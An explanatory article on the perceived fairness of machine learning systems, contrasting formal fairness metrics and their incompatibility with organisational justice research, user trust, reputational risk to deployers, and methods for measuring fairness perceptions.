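# Perceived Fairness of Machine Learning Systems: Measurement, User Trust and Reputational Harm to Deployers

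## What is perceived fairness, and how does it differ from a formal fairness metric?

Perceived fairness is a person's judgement of how fair a system, its procedure or its decision is. Researchers usually measure it by showing people a decision and asking them to rate how far they agree that it was fair. The idea comes from workplace research, in which psychologists have been asking employees about pay rises and performance reviews for some fifty years. A formal fairness metric is a quantity that an analyst computes from a system's outputs, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups. Computer scientists did most of the work on these metrics, largely separately from the psychologists. A system can satisfy a formal metric and still be perceived as unfair, or the reverse.

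Suppose a bank uses a machine learning model to decide on personal loans. A woman applies on her phone and gets a refusal within a minute. Her case is one row in the model's outputs, with a predicted probability of repayment, a cut-off and a decision to refuse. An auditor can add up thousands of such rows by sex or ethnicity and compare the totals. The woman can't see any of them. She knows what she earns, that she has never missed a payment, and that the message gave no reason. The bank's managers worry about losses on bad loans, discrimination law, and whether she will complain or move her current account to another bank.

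When a bank uses software to assess a loan application and refuses it, the applicant is the decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, whether it built the model or bought it. The refusal is an algorithmic decision even if a loan officer signed off what the software proposed. Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, use "factual fairness" for what an outsider can check against an objective standard, and "perceived fairness" for how fair the decision seems to the applicant. They presume that the two correlate. But they argue that a bank customer normally doesn't know who else got a loan, and so can do little but judge from her own result.

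### Three formal metrics

Computer scientists have proposed more than twenty formal definitions of fairness. Three of them are enough to show how the metrics work and why they conflict. Y = 1 denotes an applicant who would repay, Y = 0 one who would not, Ŷ = 1 an approval, and G the applicant's group, A or B.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when the lender approves the same share of each group:

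P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group, regardless of who would repay. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) points out that if the groups repay at different rates, even a lender with perfect foresight would fail this test.

Equalised odds brings repayment in. The lender must approve the same share of repayers in both groups (the true positive rate) and also the same share of non-repayers (the false positive rate):

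P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Predictive parity turns the condition round and starts from the approvals. Among the people who got a loan, the same share must repay in each group. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Suppose that 100 people from each group apply, and that 60 in A and 40 in B would repay. Using the model, the lender approves 75% of those in each group who would repay and 25% of those who would not.

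| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Repayers approved | 45 | 30 |
| Non-repayers approved | 10 | 15 |
| All approvals | 55 | 45 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 82% | 67% |

Equalised odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails, with 55 approvals against 45, and predictive parity fails too, at 82% against 67%. The failures even point in different directions. Someone who looks at approvals will say that the lender is hard on group B, while someone who looks at defaults among borrowers may suspect that it is lenient towards B. (A real lender has a further problem, which is that it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.)

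### Why they cannot all hold

The trouble comes from the base rates, the shares of each group that would repay. Garg and colleagues prove the point in a few lines. Within any group,

PPV = true positive rate × base rate ÷ approval rate

Equalised odds requires the same true positive rate in both groups, and demographic parity requires the same approval rate. If a lender satisfies both but the groups' base rates of repayment differ, the share of approved borrowers who repay (the positive predictive value) must also differ, which violates predictive parity. For example, if 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B would repay, a lender that approved half of all applicants by lottery would satisfy both metrics, but 60% of its borrowers in A would repay and only 40% in B.

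Some pairs of metrics are compatible, but meeting both can create another disparity between groups. The lender could meet both demographic parity and predictive parity by approving 40 people in each group, 30 of whom would repay. It would then reject half of the creditworthy applicants in A but only a quarter of those in B.

Equalised odds and predictive parity are the pair with the most public history, because of COMPAS, a tool that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, which is predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings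 belong together. For any yes-or-no prediction, with p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate (here, the share of repayers whom the lender refuses),

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because p differed, a tool with the same PPV for both groups could not also have had matching error rates, whoever built it. The same is true in the loan example. If the lender still approves 75% of repayers but requires that 80% of approved borrowers in each group repay, the false positive rate is 28% in A and 12.5% in B. Short of perfect prediction, the lender can match both PPV and error rates only by never approving a non-repayer and by refusing the same share of repayers in each group. The PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate zero in both groups. Few lenders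 are accurate or cautious enough to do this, and demographic parity would still fail.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for risk scores. They considered three conditions: a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of the predicted outcome in each group (calibration), repayers have the same average score in each group, and so do non-repayers. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases is approximately true. The paper concludes that otherwise any assignment of risk scores is open to a natural complaint of bias, whether a person or an algorithm makes it.

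According to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), calibrated scores do not rule out equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions based on them, although people sometimes read these theorems that way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the score is calibrated in both groups and the base rates are 50% and 30%. A single cut-off of 0.50 produces false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, and the false negative rates are also close (28.2% and 26.6%), so the decisions nearly satisfy equalised odds. By Chouldechova's formula, however, the second group's PPV drops from 68.5% to about 54%. Two people who both score 0.40 also now get different decisions because of their group, which an applicant who found out might well resent.

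### The four dimensions of perceived fairness

Mathematics cannot settle which of these metrics a lender ought to meet. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Organisational justice research is the branch of psychology that studies fairness at work. It counts an act as just if most people perceive it to be so, as Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001) explain in *Justice at the Millennium*, a pooled analysis of 183 studies. Most people can be wrong, so the research describes people's judgements and leaves open whether those judgements are correct.

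*How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?* (2015) also distinguishes justice rules, the standards people apply, such as consistency or politeness, from fairness, the judgement they reach. Researchers sort the rules into four categories, which accumulated over about thirty years. Colquitt (2012) recounts this history in *Organizational Justice*.

Distributive fairness is the perceived fairness of the outcome. J. Stacy Adams proposed in 1965 that people compare what they get, relative to what they put in, with what somebody else gets. The loan applicant may compare herself with a colleague on the same salary who got a loan last month. In some settings, people think it fair to share equally or to give most to whoever needs it most, instead of in proportion to what each person put in.

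Procedural fairness is the perceived fairness of how the decision was made. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people in legal disputes would give up control over the verdict as long as they could put their case. Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader set of criteria in 1980. He argued that a fair procedure is consistent across people and over time, free of bias, based on accurate information, open to correction and ethical, and that it takes account of the views of the people it affects. The applicant might ask, for example, whether the bank had her debts right and whether anyone would fix the record if it did not.

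In 1986, Robert Bies and Joseph Moag noticed that job candidates also cared about how recruiters treated them. Jerald Greenberg later divided this concern into informational and interpersonal fairness. Informational fairness is the perceived adequacy and honesty of an explanation, such as whether a bank gave an applicant the real reason for its decision soon enough to be useful. Interpersonal fairness is the perceived respect and dignity of the treatment, so a curt automated message can offend even if every figure behind it is right. Interpersonal fairness is awkward to apply to software. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies, describes it in an algorithm as not using protected data and respecting privacy, which is quite different from politeness.

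Colquitt tested the fourfold scheme with a questionnaire in 2001, and four dimensions fitted the answers better than one, two or three in two separate samples. The dimensions are far from independent, since ratings on any two typically correlate at 0.4 to 0.7 in the studies Colquitt reviews. In the same review, Colquitt distinguishes all four from outcome favourability, which is whether the person got what she wanted. An applicant who is refused a loan can still think the refusal was fair.

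The three formal metrics cover only a small part of this scheme. All of them compare outcomes across groups, so they address only distributive justice. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) see an affinity between distributive justice and demographic parity, and note that formal metrics may miss respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. Even that affinity is loose, because Adams's employee compares herself with one other person and considers what each contributed, whereas demographic parity compares whole groups and ignores contributions.

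In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) found the same limitation at Kiva, a non-profit whose website recommends small loans for the public to fund. They ran workshops with nine employees from five departments. Comparing how the recommendations distribute outcomes did not capture every fairness concern the staff raised, so the researchers adopted the organisational justice scheme to cover the rest. The participants were employees thinking about borrowers and lenders, so the study is better evidence of what a deployer wants to monitor than of how decision subjects feel.

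### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

People often confuse fairness with trust. *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness* (Colquitt and Rodell, 2011) uses Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects them to act well, whether or not one can monitor them. An applicant who uploads two years of bank statements without knowing what the bank will do with them is trusting it. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify that trust. Mayer and colleagues named ability, benevolence and integrity, which for a lender might mean that its model predicts well, that it cares what happens to its borrowers, and that it keeps to its stated principles. Applicants may still distrust a lender that has these qualities or trust one that lacks them.

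Colquitt and Rodell looked at five established questionnaire scales that treat trust as a confident expectation about another party, and four of them contained items about fairness. If a study measures trust with a scale that includes such items and finds that fairness goes with trust, part of that correlation comes from measuring fairness twice.

An organisation's reputation is the overall esteem in which it is held by a group that matters to it, such as customers, future applicants or regulators. A bank may lose one customer when a refused applicant stops trusting it, but its reputation changes only if views like hers spread. Esteem also need not change with trust, since many people think poorly of their bank but still keep their salary in it. Marcinkowski and colleagues accordingly measured reputation separately, alongside intentions to go elsewhere and to protest, when they asked students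 about algorithmic university admissions.

### When the metric and the perception part company

The lender in the table meets equalised odds exactly, yet ten people in group B who would have repaid did not get a loan. Suppose the woman with the phone is one of them, and the bank's records still show a debt she cleared last year. The lender refuses creditworthy people in group A at the same 25% rate, but she cannot see that, and knowing it would not comfort her much. By Leventhal's criteria she has complaints about accuracy and correction, and by Greenberg's she has one about the missing explanation. None of these complaints changes the metric. Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a system that meets its technical requirements but still seems unjust to the people it affects will not be trusted or accepted. This loss of trust and acceptance is a prediction, and their project, which is at an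 early theoretical stage, has no data on it yet.

In another version of this example, the approval rates stay the same but the bank handles her application differently. It tells her which two factors counted most against her, corrects its record of the old debt when she points out the error, and has a member of staff review the case. The bank still rejects her, because her other debts are high for her income. She may well call the decision fair, even though the bank fails demographic parity and predictive parity by the same margins as before.

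She could say the same of a much worse lender. Suppose it approves 75% of the repayers in A but only 50% of those in B, and 25% of the non-repayers in each group. This lender fails all three metrics, and 20 creditworthy people in B are refused a loan instead of ten. If each of them gets a courteous letter with a plausible reason, none can tell from the letter that anything is wrong.

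## Why ask people whether a system is fair instead of computing a metric?

A survey of the people refused by the lender with the courteous letters might reveal no problem, which is a good reason to compute the metric. Researchers give four arguments for asking people as well. First, metrics conflict, so someone has to choose between them. Second, metrics leave out procedure, explanation and respect. Third, people subject to a decision react to what they can see, which is rarely a group statistic. Fourth, people who bear the consequences of a decision have a claim to judge it. These arguments rest on different premises and support different uses of the answers.

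### Someone has to choose the metric

A lender that cannot satisfy every formal fairness metric has to choose which ones to meet, and that choice is a value judgement. People's opinions about fairness are evidence of what they value, so the lender should consider them when choosing.

Sengewald and Lackes (2022), in *Fair Engineering of Machine Learning Systems*, fitted a model to a public set of German credit records to predict repayment, and assumed that the bank could make only 100 loans. With a single cut-off, the bank approved 2% of applicants aged 25 or under and 12% of older ones. Among applicants who would repay, it approved 4% of the younger group and 16% of the older group. A lower cut-off for the younger group and a higher one for the older group changed the approval rates to 6% and 11%, and the rates among applicants who would repay to 9% and 14%. Removing age from the model also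 narrowed the gap, but the bank then lent to more people who defaulted. The bank also had a commercial reason to be lenient with young applicants, because the loans on which they defaulted were on average only 82% as large as those of older defaulters. Sengewald and Lackes could not determine from the data which of these policies was fair, so they turned to published studies to find out which metric lay people prefer.

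Practitioners get little help choosing a fairness metric. *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) cites interviews and surveys in which practitioners felt overwhelmed by the number of metrics. The software toolkits that compute the metrics seldom explain when to use each one.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Someone must choose a metric, but a legislature, a regulator or the bank's own board could do it instead of the public, and could defend the choice with reasons rather than a poll.

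### What output metrics leave out

If fairness includes procedure and treatment as well as outcomes, a metric computed from outputs misses part of it. People who went through the process know something about the procedure and how they were treated, and can report it.

Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, give the best evidence that people think about fairness this broadly. In July 2021 they showed short descriptions of automated decisions in several settings to members of a German online panel recruited by random sampling. The respondents rated how fair each decision was and explained their ratings in their own words. Szafran and Bach sorted 3,697 of these explanations into 23 categories under four themes: the human element in decisions, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI, and the properties of AI itself. Comparing approval rates would address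 only a small part of that list. Sengewald and Lackes found the same in their review of 23 papers, although they describe the agreement among researchers as slight.

The German respondents were judging hypothetical cases, and a list of categories shows what people bring up but not how much each item matters to them. The argument also has a gap, because a bank could check much of its procedure without asking for anyone's opinion. It could count how many refusal letters gave a specific reason, or how many days it took to correct a wrong record. These checks would cover some of what output metrics miss. Respect is harder to audit this way, because only the reader of a message can report whether it felt dismissive.

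### What applicants can see

Marcinkowski and colleagues argue that applicants who know only their own results may, in the worst case, assume they got an unfair share whenever the result is worse than they expected. Applicants will think an automated procedure is fair if they have reason to believe its data were correct and complete, but they can rarely check this, so they rely on assumptions and prejudices.

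If a customer's trust, complaints and choice of bank depend on how fair a decision seems to her, then a bank that wants to predict her reaction has to measure that perception. An equalised-odds report doesn't measure this. Marcinkowski and colleagues assume that perceived fairness strongly influences such reactions, and the argument for asking people depends on empirical evidence that it does.

Even if the premise is true, the conclusion gives the bank only a self-interested reason to care about seeming fair, which can cost less than being fair. The premise also has exceptions. Defendants scored by COMPAS could not have worked out the error rates for black and white defendants by themselves, but ProPublica published them, and from then on the public was reacting partly to a formal metric.

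### A claim to judge

The last argument is moral. Szafran and Bach point out that automated decisions mostly affect the people they concern, while a much smaller group designs the system and sets its criteria. They ask how far the public can judge a system fair when a few selected people have defined fairness. Anyone who thinks people should have a say in judging the power they are subject to will want to hear from decision subjects, even if their answers don't help predict complaints or lost customers.

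Decision subjects have a claim to judge a policy that affects them, but their interests can conflict. If a bank has only 100 loans to give, each additional loan to a 23-year-old is one fewer for somebody older. A survey also does little to honour that claim, because the bank can file the results and change nothing. An applicant has more say if she can make staff reopen her case than if she can only answer a survey.

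### Majorities, habit and missing information

Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the people in a survey, and its members rate a lender's fairness 1 out of 7 while everyone else rates it 6. The average is 5.5, which looks good. The majority standard used in organisational justice research is harmless for describing opinion, but as a test for lenders it would allow a majority to approve of discrimination.

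The obvious reply is to ask the people affected. Sengewald and Lackes question whether majority votes are the right guide, because much of the purpose of algorithmic fairness is to make systems work for minorities and disadvantaged groups. They call for more research with marginalised people. Someone still has to decide who counts as affected. Students are a natural sample for a study of hiring software because they will soon face it, but older people change jobs too. Unless researchers report the ratings group by group, the average will again hide the minority's views. Even then, if B's members call the lender unfair and A's members call it fair, the ratings show the disagreement but don't settle who is right.

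People may also accept what they are used to, a pattern philosophers call adaptive preferences. Someone from a district where banks have refused nearly everyone for decades may expect a refusal and rate it as fair. A researcher who sees only the rating cannot tell whether she approves of the decision or is resigned to it. Asking the people affected does not solve this problem, because they are the ones who have adjusted. Showing them the approval rates of other districts might help, since they may not know about the gap, but it will help less if they have come to believe that people like them deserve less.

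The remaining objection is that people know too little about the system. Lindermayr and colleagues expect people to judge a system against their own mental model of what it contains and how it works. They draw on a psychological theory in which people who lack the motivation or capacity to think something through rely on superficial cues and simple rules. The resulting mental model may be incomplete or wrong. Lay people can also find the stakes hard to weigh. For example, Sengewald and Lackes expect people without medical training to struggle to balance a false cancer alarm against a missed cancer.

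Intuitions about fairness can work against the group they seem to protect. In a survey that Marcinkowski and colleagues describe, people tended to rate age, gender and race as the least fair inputs for an algorithm, even where these might make it more accurate. But the bank in the German credit example can't set a separate cut-off for young applicants without using their age. The survey covered inputs to predictions, not cut-offs, so respondents might have accepted this use, though many might not have without an explanation of the cut-off's purpose.

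The standard answer is that people can deliberate once they are informed, and Kandul and colleagues tested a version of this in a laboratory in March 2024. Participants played the part of an employment agency that used a model's predictions to allocate places on a job-coaching programme. White job seekers did better than Black ones on every metric, by 5 percentage points in the model's accuracy, 9 points in the share of suitable candidates who got a place, and 23 points in the share of the whole group who were suitable and got a place. Some participants, chosen at random, were given a framework for considering how each result would benefit or harm the job seekers, and who deserved a place. They chose different metrics from the participants without this guidance.

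Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance lets lay people make more informed choices. Participants' choices clearly changed, but it is less clear whether they improved. The framework used to guide them reflected a particular view of what matters, including the idea that cost-effectiveness could justify inequality. A framework built around need or past discrimination might have led them to choose differently. The experiment does show that lay people's preferences between metrics depend on what they consider before stating them.

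Deliberation also has drawbacks. Sengewald and Lackes report that exposing a small group to varied viewpoints moves its vote closer to the majority's. They treat this as an advantage because a small panel can then stand in for a larger population, but it is a disadvantage for anyone worried about majorities. Informed panels also can't serve the purpose that the argument from visibility gives them. They can tell a bank what its customers would think if they knew the approval rates, but its actual customers don't know those rates and will react to the message on their phones.

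### Replacing a metric, choosing one, or adding a test

How much these objections matter depends on what a deployer does with the answers. If the answers replace formal metrics altogether, all three objections apply in full, and none of the replies overcomes them. Sampling and deliberation improve the opinions, but the deployer would still have no independent check on them. Marcinkowski and colleagues quote Shin and Park, who doubt that there is any objective standard and hold that fairness in algorithms "lies in the eye of the beholder". If that were right, there would be nothing for a metric to check. But the lender with the courteous letters would then be fair for as long as its letters convinced people that it was, and would become unfair on the day a journalist published its approval rates, even though none of its decisions had changed.

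Using people's views to choose among metrics is easier to defend. The public, or a panel of those affected, decides which kind of disparity matters most, and an auditor then measures it in the data, so nobody has to guess at approval rates from their own refusal. A majority could still choose the metric that favors it most, so the law has to limit the options. Researchers also have to let people reject the whole list. Sengewald and Lackes found only one study in their review that let participants say they preferred none of the metrics or did not know, and participants chose that answer relatively often. Even a metric chosen by the public measures only the system's outputs, not whether it explains its decisions or treats people with respect.

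The third use keeps the formal metric and adds perceived fairness as a second test. Marcinkowski and colleagues assume in their research that factual and perceived fairness are "equally important". They argue that people may fear and mistrust a system that passes technical tests, or be satisfied with one that breaks legal norms or ethical rules. This reasoning supports the more modest claim that neither kind of fairness is sufficient. Their survey of German students measures the consequences of an admissions system seeming unfair, and it could not show that the two kinds are equally important.

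At a conference in Ghent in September 2026, Lindermayr and colleagues proposed making perceived fairness an explicit requirement. Under their proposal, a system is fair only if an auditor can verify its formal properties across the whole pipeline and the people subject to its decisions assess it as fair. They want these assessments to be informed and "well-calibrated", so perception cannot be the only standard, because a judgement can be calibrated only to something outside itself.

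The proposed framework is still in development and has no data yet. The group plans to synthesise the literature, hold workshops with researchers from several disciplines, and interview people such as caseworkers and applicants about one real area of application, with surveys and experiments to follow. The framework does not yet specify what share of decision subjects must approve for a system to pass, whether each group must approve separately, or which formal metric the audit should use when metrics conflict. In the framework, people's trust in an institution also helps to shape their judgement of its system, so a well-liked bank could pass and a disliked one fail with the same software.

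Using perceived fairness in addition to a formal metric avoids the most serious part of the objection about majorities, because a lender that fails the formal test still fails it even if most people are content. The objections about habit and ignorance still apply, though less strongly, because people may rate an unfair system as fair. Refused applicants may also rate a sound decision as unfair because they are disappointed, and a deployer can raise its ratings without improving the system. A low rating is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a verdict, and a high rating should never be a reason to end an investigation that began because of a formal metric.

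### What official guidance asks for

The best-known American guidance on the risks of AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework is voluntary and applies to any sector. It warns that standards of fairness are hard to define because perceptions of fairness "differ among cultures and may shift depending on application", and advises organisations to take these differences into account. Deployers outside the West would have had little research to help them do so. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues had found by early 2021, 23 took place in the United States and only one each in South Korea and China. Another four covered several countries.

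Parts of the framework resemble the arguments for asking people. NIST wants human judgement to decide which metrics and thresholds an organisation uses. It accepts that analysis can reveal a trade-off without determining how to resolve it. It also notes that a system with roughly balanced predictions across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, so reducing harmful bias is not enough to make a system fair. But NIST's observation that people often perceive AI systems as more objective than humans, whether or not they are, supports the sceptics.

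Under the practical items, organisations should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. They should consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much to consult. They should give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and use this feedback in evaluating the system. They should also record improvements or declines in performance based on consultations that include those communities. A bank could do all of this without asking any applicant to rate how fair her decision was. The bank would learn something about perceived fairness from complaints and appeals, but only about the views of people who file them.

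NIST also counts damage to an organisation among the possible harms of AI. Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, lists the three kinds in its guide to the framework: harm to business operations, harm from security breaches or financial loss, and harm to reputation. Reputational harm is therefore a recognised risk for deployers, but its inclusion in a list of examples is not evidence of how often unfair systems cause it or whether applicants' ratings would help predict it.

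General commitments to fairness are much more common than instructions to measure perceptions of it. The OECD and the European Union's expert group on AI both make fairness a main principle of trustworthy AI, and Starke and colleagues cite a count in which more than 80% of AI ethics guidelines mention it. A bank can endorse such a principle and test it with formal metrics alone. Voluntary guidance cannot settle what binding law requires. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported, in a discussion that covered consumer finance, housing and employment, that American regulators and courts had no uniform approach to measuring impermissible bias.

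The American guidance, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is also being revised, according to a notice on its web edition. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The current text defines fairness partly in terms of equity, so the passage on differing perceptions of fairness may be changed or removed.

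## How is perceived fairness measured?

A bank that wants to ask applicants about fairness has to decide whose views to measure, what those people will see or experience, which questions to ask them, how to combine their answers, and what to compare the result with.

Suppose a bank surveys people whose loan applications it has just refused. Each applicant rereads the refusal message and rates four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One applicant gives 5 to "The decision was fair", 3 to "The bank had the right information about me", 2 to "The bank explained its reasons" and 6 to "The decision was biased". Agreement with the last statement counts against the bank, so the analyst reverses that score from 6 to 2, then averages the four scores to get 3. An average of 3.4 across all refused applicants would mean little by itself, because no point on the scale marks where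 unfair turns into fair. It becomes useful when compared with another average, such as 4.1 among people who got a different message.

The average gives every statement the same weight, but Lindermayr and colleagues expect people to weigh the four dimensions of fairness differently. If so, two applicants with the same score may have different complaints. The researchers also expect people to judge both the particular decision and the system as a whole. An applicant may think the bank's software is sensible but its decision about her is wrong, so each question must make clear which one it is about.

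### Described, simulated and real decisions

In a vignette study, people read about a case and rate how fair it is. The researcher can change one detail, such as whether a bank gave a reason for its decision, and assign the versions at random, so any difference in average ratings beyond chance comes from that detail. Vignettes also let researchers ask about systems that nobody has built yet and give participants information that applicants never learn, such as the approval rates of two groups. But participants have nothing at stake, so their ratings of an imaginary refusal may not match how they would feel about their own.

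Some studies measure perceived fairness by simulating a decision that participants believe will affect them. Wang, Harper and Zhu told crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, that an algorithm would determine whether they qualified for "Master" status. According to van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, participants first read how developers had built the algorithm and how it performed for different demographic groups. They said whether they expected to qualify, received a result that was in fact random, and then rated the algorithm's fairness. Because the result was random, those who qualified were no more deserving than those who didn't, so the researchers could isolate the effect of winning or losing. The method requires deceiving participants, and because Master status matters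 less than a mortgage, it probably can't show how strongly people react when the stakes are high.

Real decision subjects know what it is like to depend on a system. *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence* (van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves, 2023) describes studies of ride-hailing drivers in India and the United States. Drivers for the Indian company Ola were unsure how it calculated their ratings, and many had never had a smartphone or internet access before. American drivers for Uber and Lyft wanted autonomy and resented how closely the companies controlled them. Someone writing a vignette about fair pay might not have thought of either complaint. However, researchers can seldom decide who gets which treatment in such studies, which makes it hard to tell what shaped people's perceptions. If refused applicants rate a bank lower than approved ones,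 the cause could be the refusal, the message that came with it, or the money troubles behind it.

Few studies observe people in the setting where they use a system. In their 2023 review, van Berkel and colleagues classified 283 studies from 200 papers. They found 23 field studies, while participants completed 130 studies remotely, usually as online surveys or tasks. About 92% of the 283 studies observed people only once, so they could not show whether a first reaction lasts.

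### Single questions, scales, choices and free answers

The simplest way to measure perceived fairness is to ask one question, such as "How fair was this decision?", with five or seven possible answers (a Likert item). It takes seconds to answer and lets people apply their own idea of fairness, but a low rating doesn't show whether they objected to the outcome, the procedure or the tone of the decision letter.

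A justice scale has several statements for each dimension. Researchers usually start from the organisational justice questionnaires of Colquitt and colleagues and replace the employer with an algorithm. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues did this for chatbots in *On a Scale of 1 to 5* and ended up with ten statements. For example, people rated whether a chatbot's outcomes were unbiased, based on accurate information, just, and polite, and whether the explanations of those outcomes were honest and thorough.

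Other researchers ask people to choose between algorithms. Srivastava and colleagues showed participants the results of two hypothetical algorithms side by side, then worked out which formal fairness metric best matched their choices. Choosing forces people to face a trade-off that they could avoid by rating both algorithms highly, but it can't show whether they find the preferred one acceptable. Pierson instead defined a fair distribution in advance and asked participants how much they approved of it, which measures agreement with the researcher's own definition.

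Free-text answers are the least constrained by the researcher's own categories. Szafran and Bach, for example, derived their categories from what the German respondents wrote instead of fixing them beforehand. But people must then sort the answers, and they may disagree. Two expert raters disagreed even on an easier task, choosing which abstracts belonged in the review by Starke and colleagues. Their agreement was 0.55 on a first batch and 0.74 on a second, after they had discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

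Of the 39 studies in that review, seven used single items, 16 adapted existing fairness scales, and three inferred fairness from stated preferences between systems. Starke and colleagues found no validated multidimensional fairness scale designed for algorithmic decisions. Every scale in use came from research on decisions made by people. Tolsdorf and colleagues later examined 43 studies from the longer, published version of the review and found that 19 used single-item measures. Only one study had even partly validated its instrument.

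### Reliability and validity

Validating an instrument means collecting evidence that it is reliable and that it measures what its name suggests. A reliable instrument gives consistent results. An applicant whose opinion has not changed should give about the same answer a week later, and her answers to similar questions should agree. Researchers express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than noise, such as a misread question or a bad mood.

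Adding questions cancels some of the noise. If k equally good items correlate with one another at r, the reliability of their average is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single item with a reliability of 0.6 is rather noisy, but the average of four such items reaches 0.86. Cronbach's alpha, the statistic most studies report, rests on the same reasoning. It needs at least two items, so a researcher who asks one question once cannot estimate how reliable the answer was.

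Noise matters most when researchers relate fairness to something else, such as trust, because it makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Statisticians call this attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose that perceived fairness and trust truly correlate at 0.5, and that a study measures fairness using a single question with a reliability of 0.6 and trust with a reliability of 0.9. The expected correlation in the data is 0.5 × √0.54, or about 0.37. Fairness then seems to account for 13.5% of the variation in trust, when the real figure is 25%. Replacing the single question with the four-item average would raise the expected correlation to 0.44. A weak correlation in a study with one fairness question may therefore be partly due to measurement error.

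The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If an applicant answers both sets of questions in the same bad mood, or the trust scale contains items about fairness, the errors become correlated and the observed correlation between the measures can be too high. Correcting for attenuation without checking for this will make any overestimate worse.

A measure of perceived fairness is valid if its scores reflect perceived fairness and not something else. Four versions of "I am happy with this result" would be very reliable, but they would measure outcome favourability. Validity is harder to establish than reliability because no one can observe a perception directly and compare the score with it. Researchers instead check whether the items cover the concept, whether they group together as theory predicts, and whether the scores relate to other measures as expected. A measure's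 name is a poor guide to what it measures. Starke and colleagues note that some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" only for the choice of input data, while social scientists usually include consistency and the chance to have a decision revoked. Two studies can therefore report opposite results about procedural fairness and both be right, because they measured different things.

Tolsdorf and colleagues tested their ten chatbot statements on 122 Americans. The answers were consistent enough for the scale to count as reliable, but they formed a single factor, meaning that ratings of the ten statements tended to rise and fall together. The scale therefore did not reproduce the separate dimensions of the original questionnaire, and a researcher could not use it to show that a chatbot did well on procedure and badly on respect. Tolsdorf and colleagues suspect that other studies with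 adapted versions of the scale have the same problem. The wording may be partly to blame, since eight of the ten statements begin with "Outcomes generated by AI chatbots", including those about bias and accurate information, which traditionally count as procedure. People may also have only a general opinion of chatbots, whereas employees form separate impressions of their pay, their appraisal and their boss.

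The other scales in the pilot had problems despite earlier validation. A published 12-item questionnaire on AI literacy performed so badly that the researchers discarded it, and a published scale of trust in computers produced three factors instead of the four its developers had found. A sample of 122 is small for this kind of analysis, so some of these failures could be due to chance.

### The attempts of 2025

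Several groups have since worked on instruments designed to measure the perceived fairness of algorithms. Mishra and Khazanchi started with the people who build the systems. Their 2023 paper, *Assessing Perceived Fairness from Machine Learning Developer's Perspective*, describes online discussions with nine staff from three large American companies (an insurer, a railway and a logistics firm). The participants wrote down what makes a machine learning application fair, what shaped their beliefs about it and which tools they used.

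Mishra and Khazanchi (2025), in *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process*, combined those discussions with justice theory and proposed three attributes with eleven parts. Transparency covers traceability, explainability and fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Accountability covers accuracy, consistency, correctability, ethicality and governance. Representativeness covers whether the developers considered the population when building the system, training it and interpreting its outputs.

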